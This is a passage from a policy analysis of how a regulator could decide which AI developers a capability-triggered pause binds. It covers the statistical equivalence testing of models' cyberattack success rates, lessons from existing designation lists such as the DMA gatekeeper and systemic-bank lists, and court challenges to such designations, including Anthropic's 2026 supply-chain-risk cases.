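where p₁ and p₂ are the models' success rates and d is the margin. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The figure 1.282 gives an 80% chance of recognising two models that really are equal. With success rates near 50% and a margin of 20 points, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.5 / 0.04, or about 107 runs for each model.

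Ten runs per model could never show that two models are within the margin of each other at these success rates. If each model finished 5 of 10, the interval around the difference in their success rates would extend about 37 points either way, well beyond the margin. With 107 runs per model it shrinks to about 11 points, so two models pass if their observed rates are within about 9 points of each other.

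A regulator deciding whom to pause needs to show only that a rival's model is not much worse than the triggering model. It does not need to rule out that the rival's model is much better, since that model would be at least as dangerous. This takes one test instead of two, and fewer runs.

| Margin | Runs per model to show equality in both directions | Runs per model to show the rival is not much worse |
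|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 48 | 34 |
| 20 points | 107 | 77 |
| 10 points | 428 | 309 |

A regulator could afford this many runs. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $500, and 107 runs cost about $54,000. ARC Prize's tests of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 at each setting. A paused developer could lose far more than that in a day. Finding enough time and enough varied tests is harder. A hundred runs on one simulated network measure a model's performance there precisely but reveal little about how it would do on others, so the regulator should spread the runs over several networks, though AISI had only two in May.

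### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on how much a difference in success rate changes the danger. An attacker who tries three times with a model that finishes an attack 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. That is slightly better than one try with a model that finishes 60% of the time. Even a wide gap hardly matters when failure does little to set the attacker back, but it matters a good deal when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials, and a narrower margin then makes sense.

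This reasoning suggests a simpler question for some cyber capabilities, namely whether the rival's model can finish the attack at all within a realistic budget. GPT-5.5's first success had already shown that it could. A model that fails every time is harder to judge. At 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and it takes 59 to bring that upper limit below 5%.

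### Decisions and retests

Developers should be able to ask for a retest, because testers make mistakes and test environments break. But if a test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of clearing it at least once. The regulator can prevent this by judging the new runs together with the old ones. It should discard earlier runs only if the developer shows a specific fault in them.

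A clearance should apply only to the version the regulator tested. AISI draws the same lesson from Mythos Preview, whose results improved without a new model release. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A company cleared at the start of a six-month pause could easily have a dangerous model before the pause ends, so it should report new checkpoints and submit them for testing.

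### Who has to prove equivalence

Even a careful test will often be inconclusive, and whether the rival is paused then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A law could require the regulator to show that a rival's model is equivalent before pausing the rival. Or it could presume that every developer inside a compute band has an equivalent model until the developer shows otherwise.

If the burden of proof is on the regulator, no company has to stop work without evidence about its own model. But companies would have strong reason to delay access, supply an awkward test harness and dispute the results, because they could keep training until the regulator made a finding. The regulator could treat a refusal of access as proof of equivalence, but slow, grudging cooperation would be harder to punish. EU law puts the burden in roughly the same place for mitigation measures, since Article 93 requires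 an evaluation that raises a substantiated concern.

A presumption gives developers a reason to test their models quickly, and those with clearly weaker models can escape it soon. Suppose the triggering model succeeds 60% of the time, and a rival must show that its own model is more than 20 points worse. A rival whose model succeeds 10% of the time would need about 23 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of showing this. A rival whose model succeeds 30% of the time would need about 278 runs of each. Developers whose models come closest to the triggering model's success rate would therefore stay bound longest.

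The objection to presuming that a rival's model has the dangerous capability is that the company must then prove a negative. Even if the model does badly on every test, officials can say that better elicitation would have brought out the ability. The company also benefits from a weak result, so officials could not rely on tests it ran itself. Both problems are manageable if independent testers do the work and the law sets in advance how many expert days, tokens and runs are enough. If the model still does not show the capability after that, the pause should not bind the company.

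The formula for the two errors helps to choose between the burdens. For a severe threshold, even a small chance of danger justifies covering a rival, so a presumption is reasonable. For a milder one, the regulator should need evidence first. The burden could also vary with compute, so that for a severe threshold, developers in the one-order band would face the presumption while testing lasts, and those in the wider testing band could keep working unless the regulator showed equivalence.

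The EU's rules for classifying models already combine the two approaches, though for a different purpose. They include a presumption based on training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its impact matches that of the most advanced models, which it judges partly from capability evaluations. A pause law that used a presumption would also need a deadline. If the regulator had not finished its tests within, say, six weeks, the burden of proof should pass to it. Otherwise, slow testing would keep companies with harmless models idle for as long as the pause lasted.

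## Drawing up and maintaining a list of designated developers

The capability tests take weeks, and a regulator can't start them until it knows which companies to test and what models they have. It can settle much of this in advance by designation, an official decision that a named firm or model falls under a set of duties. Designated developers would keep working, with some duties to report and allow testing, until any company's model crossed the threshold. From that day the pause would bind every company on the list.

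An early list should also be fairer. Nobody knows before a trigger which company will cross the threshold first, so officials would find it harder to write the criteria around a firm they favoured or disliked. Companies could dispute a compute estimate or the status of an affiliate before a pause cut their revenue. Anthropic had no such chance in June 2026, when it had to switch off two products on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

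No AI law is known to use a list in this way. But regulators have kept lists of online platforms, banks and insurers for years, and the EU's AI Act provides for a list of models.

### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online services connect businesses with their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three numerical tests:

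- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

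A company that meets all of these must notify the Commission within two months, using a standard form described in a Commission report on the Austrian Parliament's website. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company, which then has six months to comply. The first decisions, in September 2023, covered six companies and 22 of their services, according to Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*.

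The company may send arguments against designation with its notification. The Commission can reject them within the 45 days unless they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, it can open an investigation, which it tries to finish in five months. Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* notes that companies therefore face two tests, one stricter than the other, and can raise wider legal questions once they have passed the first. Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service and Apple's iMessage escaped designation this way.

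Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as ‘gatekeeper’ under DMA* reports that the social network X notified the European Commission on 4 March 2024, came under investigation in May and learned on 16 October that it was not a gatekeeper. X had no gatekeeper duties during the more than seven months this took. Booking.com notified at about the same time and became a gatekeeper on 13 May, after exactly 45 working days, according to LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025).

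Some companies argued that what looked like one service was really several, each with fewer users than the whole. Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* has a section on this issue. AI developers could try the same argument about versions of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were separate products with the same underlying model, and a list that counted them separately would invite such disputes.

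The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the numerical thresholds, if an investigation shows that its service is an important and entrenched gateway. It considers factors such as how hard it is for users to switch, and aims to finish within 12 months. Apple's iPadOS was the first service it designated this way, in April 2024, about eight months after opening the investigation. The Commission found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

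The Act also discourages stalling. If a company below the thresholds persistently fails to cooperate with an investigation, the Commission may designate it on the facts available. A similar rule would help when developers are slow to cooperate with capability tests, because officials would need to show only the failure to cooperate and some evidence of capability.

Gatekeepers can ask to leave the list at any time, but only if the facts have changed substantially or the original decision rested on wrong or incomplete information. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years and look for new ones at least every year. Duties continue during these reviews, so a gatekeeper cannot delay them by requesting one.

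### The yearly list of systemic banks

Each November, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, lists the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Board named its first group in 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. Supervisors collect 13 indicators from a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world, any others on the previous year's list and any that national supervisors add. The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial institutions, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, and complexity. A bank's score on an indicator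 is

10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for the whole sample).

The Committee averages the indicators within each category, using slightly different weights in one of them, and then averages the five categories. A bank with 130 points or more goes on the list.

A bank with €2 trillion of total exposures at the end of 2024 would score 178 for size, since the sample's total was €112.282 trillion, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. If it scored 100 in each of the other four categories, its average would be 116 and it would stay off the list. If it scored 120 in each, its average would be 132 and it would be listed.

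Listed banks then fall into buckets 100 points wide, with extra capital of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks. Only BNP Paribas and Japan's MUFG changed buckets, and the membership has stayed the same since 2023 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the 2.5% bucket. Regulators try to keep the 3.5% bucket above it empty, to deter banks from growing into it (Portfolio, 2026, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*).

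Two features of the method would carry over well to AI. The sample is at least two and a half times as long as the list, so supervisors already hold data on the banks most likely to join it. Supervisors may also add a bank on their own judgement, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare and wants the reasons documented and verifiable. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement, and foreign supervisors need a stronger one to raise it. For AI, this rule would make it harder for a government to excuse its own national champion or single out another country's.

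Relative scoring would work badly for AI developers. A bank's score falls when the rest of the sample grows, even if the bank is no smaller. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 10% of the five leading developers' computing capacity in December 2025. If OpenAI had doubled its capacity, SpaceXAI's share would have fallen below 8%, though SpaceXAI could still have trained the same models.

The list also takes effect slowly. Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas's new bucket is based on data from 31 December 2025 and that its higher requirement begins two years later, on 1 January 2028. A reduction in the requirement can apply at once unless the national authority delays it. This two-year delay is tolerable for banks because they need time to raise capital and the list hardly changes.

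### The Oversight Council and its four companies

The United States tried designating financial companies one at a time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs and which includes the heads of the main financial regulators. The Council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary.

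The Council's 2012 rules first selected companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. The Council then reviewed existing regulatory and public information about them, and asked those still under consideration for their own data. Later guidance dropped the numerical thresholds, but the Act's deadlines remain. A company has 30 days after receiving a written explanation of its proposed designation to request a hearing. The Council must hold the hearing within 30 days of the request and decide within 60 days of the hearing.

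The Council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of the review, so that stage alone took 17 months.

All four were off the list by October 2018. GE Capital was released in June 2016 after selling businesses until it had less than half its former assets. AIG, which had also shrunk, followed in 2017. A federal judge had already struck down MetLife's designation. Prudential had not shrunk, but the Council released it based on a new analysis of how its distress would spread. By then, a change of administration had replaced many of the members who had designated it. The new analysis may have been better, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the evidence had changed or only the people judging it. The same doubt would arise with AI developers if political appointees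 could vote a company off the list. Written exit criteria would reduce that doubt.

GE Capital's exit is the better precedent. The Council had explained which features of the company worried it, the company removed them, and the Council ended the designation.

The Dodd-Frank Act also has an emergency procedure, which lets the Council designate a company by the same two-thirds vote but without the usual notice and hearing, if it finds this necessary to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. The Council must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, the Council has 15 days to hold it, and a final decision must follow within 30 days. A dispute should therefore end within about eight weeks, with the designation in force throughout. The Council never used this procedure against AIG, GE Capital, Prudential or MetLife, but it would work well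 for adding a developer during a pause.

### Models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists models instead of companies. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation from the EU's Parliament and member states.

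The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In that notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

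The Commission can also designate models that nobody has notified to it or that fall below the compute line. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, capabilities in tests, and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Commission's guidance adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for a threshold such as autonomous cyberattack.

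A provider can ask for reassessment six months after such a designation, and again six months after any refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 does not expressly provide for reassessment of models classified by compute alone, whose providers can argue against classification when they notify the Commission. A pause would need a faster way to remove developers from the list, because it might last only six months.

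The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or published the list, though it may have received notifications privately. The duties on providers began in August 2025. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models that had probably reached 10^25 operations, and at least some of them must be on the EU market. Models released before August 2025 have a transition period, which may explain part of the delay.

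The Commission knows which companies to question about safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions it sent in August. The article does not name them. Thirty companies is a sensible size for a reporting group, but far more than anyone would want to pause.

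The Commission did put one AI product on a public list in 2026, under a different law. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to the public. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared about 159 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to 31 March; the threshold for designation is 45 million. The number of people who use ChatGPT has little to do with whether its model can attack a computer, so a regulator choosing whom to pause should not use this list as a shortcut.

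### Why a list begun after the trigger comes late

The table shows how long each procedure takes in months, counting 45 working days as two months. The starting points differ and are listed in the second column. The first three rows assume that everyone uses the full time allowed, and the next three use actual dates.

| Procedure | Clock starts | Decision | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, no serious rebuttal | Company meets the thresholds | 4 | 10 |
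| Digital Markets Act, rebuttal investigated | Company meets the thresholds | 9 | 15 |
| Digital Markets Act, company below the thresholds | Investigation opens | 12 | 18 |
| Systemic banks, 2026 list | Date of the data | 11 | 24 |
| Oversight Council, MetLife | Last stage of review begins | 17 | 17 |
| Digital Services Act, ChatGPT | End of the period measured | 5 | 9 |
| AI Act, compute presumption | Model crosses 10^25 | None needed; notice within half a month | No waiting period in Article 52 |

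Suppose a model crosses a threshold on 1 January 2027, triggering a six-month freeze, and a rival developer is four months behind. If officials started a list that day on the ordinary Digital Markets Act timetable, they would designate the rival in early May, just as it reached the threshold. The rival's duties would begin in November, four months after the freeze ended. A serious rebuttal by the rival would add another five months.

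Removing the compliance period would help most, since a company needs much less time to stop a training run than to redesign an app store. But the decision would still come in May. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would grow about 1.8-fold before the decision. With the compliance period, it would grow more than fourfold in the ten months before the duties applied.

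With a standing list, officials could send the pause order to every listed developer on 1 January. If they then learned of a laboratory they had missed, an emergency procedure like the Oversight Council's would bind it the same day and settle any dispute by the end of February.

The AI Act's presumption is the fastest procedure in the table because it relies on the company's own figures, and the Commission has to act only if it disagrees. A pause law could build its list the same way, but officials would still need to check the figures.

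### Rules for a list of AI developers

The regulator would keep a wide reporting group and a narrower list of developers that a pause would bind at once. The reporting group should include any developer that has carried out or plans a training run within one and a half orders of magnitude of the largest, and any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers in this group would report their training runs, affiliates and chips, and submit their strongest models for testing. The pause list would contain developers within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and any smaller developer whose model had matched the leaders in a capability test. Once the regulator had enough test results, it could remove developers from the pause list if their models were clearly weaker.

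When a list is made before the trigger, nobody knows which model will cross the threshold or on which capability, a problem that the gatekeeper and bank lists avoid. The regulator can handle this by recording each developer's results separately for cyberattack, biology and any other threshold. A pause over cyberattack might then bind a developer that a pause over biological weapons would not. If the triggering model turned out to be smaller than the largest run, the regulator would lower the compute band that day and add the companies this brought in.

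Developers should be able to submit any evidence about what their models can do, including independent test results and compute records. The regulator should not consider claims that a model is useful or economically important. Under Recital 23 of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission should similarly disregard arguments that a company's service brings efficiencies. Safeguards are a harder case, because a company with excellent safeguards will feel that it deserves to stay off the list. But safeguards can fail and take time to assess, so it seems better to list developers by capability and consider safeguards when deciding who may resume work.

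Companies need a way to leave the list. A bank can leave such a list by shrinking, but a developer can't easily make a trained model less capable, and it may keep a copy of the weights even after it withdraws the product. A developer should be able to leave if new tests show that its strongest model lacks the listed capability, or if it has given up large training runs and has transferred or verifiably deleted the models that put it on the list. If a company sells its models, the buyer should take its place on the list. The DSA allows the Commission to revoke a designation after a service has stayed below the user threshold for a year, and a similar waiting period would stop developers from timing their training runs to avoid the list.

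The list needs revising at least every three months, and whenever a company reports a run or a checkpoint that would change its place. The bank method's yearly data would be far too old. The 2026 bank list came out nearly 11 months after the date of its data, and if the size of the leading AI training run grows fivefold a year, it would grow more than fourfold in that time. The definition could stay fixed for longer. The Basel Committee reviews its method every three years but reruns the calculation every year, so banks can plan around stable rules while their scores change.

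### The costs of a standing list

The list would give companies a continuing reason to lobby. A leader would want its nearest rivals on it, and a company behind the leaders would want a short list that left it free to catch up. The Oversight Council's experience suggests that a determined company can outlast the officials who designated it. But lobbying would be fiercer after a trigger, when each company would know exactly what it would lose by being listed and the regulator would have only days to respond. It seems better to argue about the list beforehand, more calmly and over published numbers.

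An out-of-date list is a more serious problem because it can give officials false confidence. They may treat a company's absence from the list as evidence that its models are safe, when in fact nobody has looked recently. The danger is greatest with new laboratories. A gatekeeper needs three years of user numbers to meet the presumption, but a company that raised several billion dollars in the spring could have a dangerous model by the following winter. The regulator would have to search cloud providers' records and chip sales for companies missing from its reporting group, rather than wait for them to report themselves.

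Customers and investors might also read a public list as an official ranking of the best AI companies, which would help the firms on it. Others might prefer an unlisted developer whose work a pause could not interrupt. The Basel Committee worries about the first effect in banking, where investors may expect governments to rescue banks that are too important to fail, which gives those banks an unfair advantage. The effect is probably smaller for AI, since the leading companies are already well known and being listed would not imply a rescue. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would learn little from the names alone, but they would learn which weights to steal if the list also scored each model's skill at cyberattack.

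The regulator should therefore publish the criteria, the names and a short reason for each decision, and keep detailed test results confidential. It could also list developers alphabetically instead of ranking them. The bank list sorts its members into buckets because each bucket has a different capital requirement, but a pause needs no such order.

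## Making a designation that survives a court challenge

A listed company that faces months without training will probably sue, and the published reasons for its listing give it something to challenge. An American judge will ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and explained itself reasonably. The judge can set a decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. In the EU, companies challenge the European Commission in the General Court, which checks the law and the facts but leaves the Commission some latitude in complex economic and technical judgements. Appeals go to the Court of Justice.

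Suing does not suspend the decision in either the US or the EU. The company has to ask for interim relief, an order that suspends the decision until the court rules. American judges weigh the company's chance of winning, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair, the harm to the other side, and the public interest. EU judges consider much the same factors.

### MetLife and the Council's own guidance

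MetLife, an American insurer, sued the Financial Stability Oversight Council in January 2015, a month after the Council designated it. MetLife argued that it was not eligible, that the Council had broken its own rules, and that the Council had ignored the costs. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the first argument in March 2016 but accepted the other two and struck down the designation.

The Council's 2012 guidance sorted its criteria into two groups. It used size, connections with other firms and the difficulty of replacing a company's services to assess how much damage the company's failure would do. It used debt, liquidity and existing supervision to assess how vulnerable the company was to failing. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed the company was already in distress and used all the criteria to measure the damage. An agency may change its approach, but Collyer held that it must admit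 and explain the change. But the Council insisted that nothing had changed. She also found that the Council had assumed heavy losses for MetLife's counterparties without estimating them.

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Council weigh any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", but does not tell it to consider the cost of designation. Six months after MetLife's designation, the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that a regulator told to act where "appropriate" must normally consider cost, and Collyer applied that ruling. MetLife had said that federal supervision would cost it billions, and she reasoned that such costs might weaken the company.

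The designation was in force for 15 months, but the Federal Reserve did not finish its capital rules for insurers in that time. The Council appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court reviewed Collyer's reasoning. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that required it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress, and in 2023 it removed both requirements.

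### Online platforms against the Commission

ByteDance, TikTok's parent, met the Digital Markets Act's numerical tests for a gatekeeper but argued that it was a challenger to Meta and Google. It said that its market value came mostly from China, that it had no network of linked services, and that TikTok's users also used rival apps. In February 2024 the president of the General Court refused interim relief because ByteDance had not shown that obeying would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and its duties began in March. The court dismissed the case in July, eight months after ByteDance sued. It reasoned that a high worldwide value showed that the company had the money to exploit its European audience, and that TikTok had grown within a few years to half the size of Facebook or Instagram. ByteDance appealed, and a year after the judgment the Court of Justice had still not ruled.

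The European Commission designated Zalando, a German fashion retailer, as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act because about 83 million people used its site each month. Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and it argued in court that only visitors exposed to the other sellers' listings should count. It estimated that there were about 31 million of them, below the threshold of 45 million. In September 2025 the General Court held that the Commission could count everyone, because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen those listings. A pause law could similarly count all of a developer's computing operations together if the developer cannot separate those of one training run from those of another.

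Amazon challenged the 45 million threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose systemic risks and that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court disagreed in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's rights but held that lawmakers had wide discretion and could reasonably think that shops of that size spread illegal goods to many people.

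Amazon had also asked the court to suspend two duties. In September 2023 the court's president suspended one of them, the duty to publish a library of the advertisements on Amazon's site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice restored it. He accepted that publication might do Amazon serious and irreparable harm, but thought a suspension that could last years would do more damage to the law's aims. If a pause lasted six months, the same two rulings would free a company from the duty for the whole period.

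Meta and TikTok successfully challenged the annual fee that large platforms pay the Commission for their supervision. The fee depends on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. In September 2025 the General Court held that the method had to be set in a delegated act, a general rule that the EU's Parliament and member states can veto. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the mistake. The Commission's method for counting training compute is in guidelines that do not bind providers, so a provider just over the threshold might try a similar argument.

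### Ralls, Xiaomi and TikTok

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training range in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) ordered construction to stop, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's security findings, but in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that Ralls had a constitutional due process right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. The ruling came 22 months after Ralls sued, and the orders remained in force throughout. The parties settled in 2015.

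Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won much faster. In January 2021 the Pentagon put it on a list of companies tied to the Chinese military, and a ban on Americans buying its shares was due to begin on 15 March. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the ban on 12 March. The Pentagon's main evidence was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. Contreras ruled that this was far too little. In May the Pentagon agreed to take the company off the list.

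Later rulings seemed to give the Pentagon more freedom. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, under a newer version of the law. He relied partly on an article the Pentagon had added to the record only after Hesai asked for judgment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). Two months later he upheld the listing of DJI, a drone maker, in a case that the law firm White & Case said showed courts' strong deference on national security.

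The D.C. Circuit partly undid both rulings in August 2026. In Hesai's case, Circuit Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that reversed the Pentagon's earlier win. Akin, Hesai's law firm, calls this the first decision to hold that listed companies have a right to due process before a listing becomes final (*James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer*, 2026). But the court left Hesai on the list (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*). The Pentagon must now show Hesai the unclassified evidence and consider its reply, according to a company statement in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026).

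In its report on DJI, the Pentagon blacked out everything except the heading in the section explaining how the company contributed to China's defence industry. Friedman accepted the Pentagon's claim without reading the classified version. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for him to read that version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. DJI stays listed in the meantime. It lost its due process claim, partly because it has 90% of the world's consumer drone market and could not show that the label had shut it out of business.

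Also in August, another judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical contractor. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. Courts still defer to the government on security judgements, but they have become readier to check whether evidence supports them.

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by naming the company in the statute, because that leaves no agency decision for a court to call arbitrary. It did this in an April 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech and singled it out. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, ruling that TikTok's scale and its exposure to Chinese government control justified special treatment. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce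 it.

A pause statute that named the developers it covers would have the same legal strength, but it would become outdated quickly because only another act of Congress could add a new laboratory.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had licensed its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded a licence for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He signed the designations on 3 March under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a section of the defence procurement code and concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition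 Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March, 17 days after the suit began, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after the two announcements. In it, the government claimed that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but it could not show that the company had that access and later dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Its remaining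 reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the memorandum tied to the company's statements in the press.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing when no emergency prevented one. The designation also broke the procurement law, which requires the Secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. His notices discussed none. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote it. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction, even by seven days.

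In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military operations during a war. They took no position on who was right and set a fast timetable for the case.

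On 25 September the same court upheld the designation two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law more narrowly.

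The two courts also disagreed about whether the missing procedure mattered. Lin held that the government could not call its errors harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The D.C. Circuit majority thought a hearing would have changed nothing, according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work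 for the Pentagon.

### How long the cases took

The table measures each case from the day the company sued.

| Case | Time to ruling | Result | Restriction in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | 14 months | Company won | In force |
| ByteDance | 8 months | Commission won | In force from the compliance date |
| Zalando | 26 months | Commission won | In force from the compliance date |
| Amazon | 28 months | Commission won | In force, with one duty suspended for six months |
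| Meta and TikTok, fees | 19 months | Companies won, but the fees stood for up to a year | In force |
| Ralls | 22 months | Company won a hearing | In force |
| Xiaomi | 6 weeks, interim only | Company won | Share-buying ban never began |
| Hesai | 27 months | Company won a hearing but stays listed | In force apart from a short gap |
| TikTok | 8 months | Government won | Not yet in force |
| Anthropic, California | 17 days to interim relief, under 6 months to judgment | Company won | Blocked after 17 days |
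| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 6½ months | Government won, rehearing sought | In force |

Only one final judgment in the table came within six months, so a company that challenges a six-month pause will probably get its final judgment after the pause has ended.

### A checklist for a pause order

1. Set the numbers and the methods before the trigger, in the legal form that the statute requires. This lesson carries over best, because courts rarely disturb a threshold that lawmakers fixed in advance. But published methods also bind the regulator. If its rules promise 77 test runs of each model and it stops after 20 because time is short, it has repeated the Council's mistake with MetLife unless it says so and explains why. The rules should therefore include a shorter test for emergencies.

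2. Tie every listing to evidence about that company. On the first day, a regulator may have nothing but compute figures for the triggering developer's rivals. The order should say openly that it rests on a presumption, and test results should replace that reason within weeks. Two companies with the same results must get the same treatment, or the regulator must explain the difference. Officials should finish the file before anyone announces the decision, and should leave the company's opinions out of it. Several leading developers campaign publicly on how to regulate AI, so a careless post by a minister could support a claim of retaliation.

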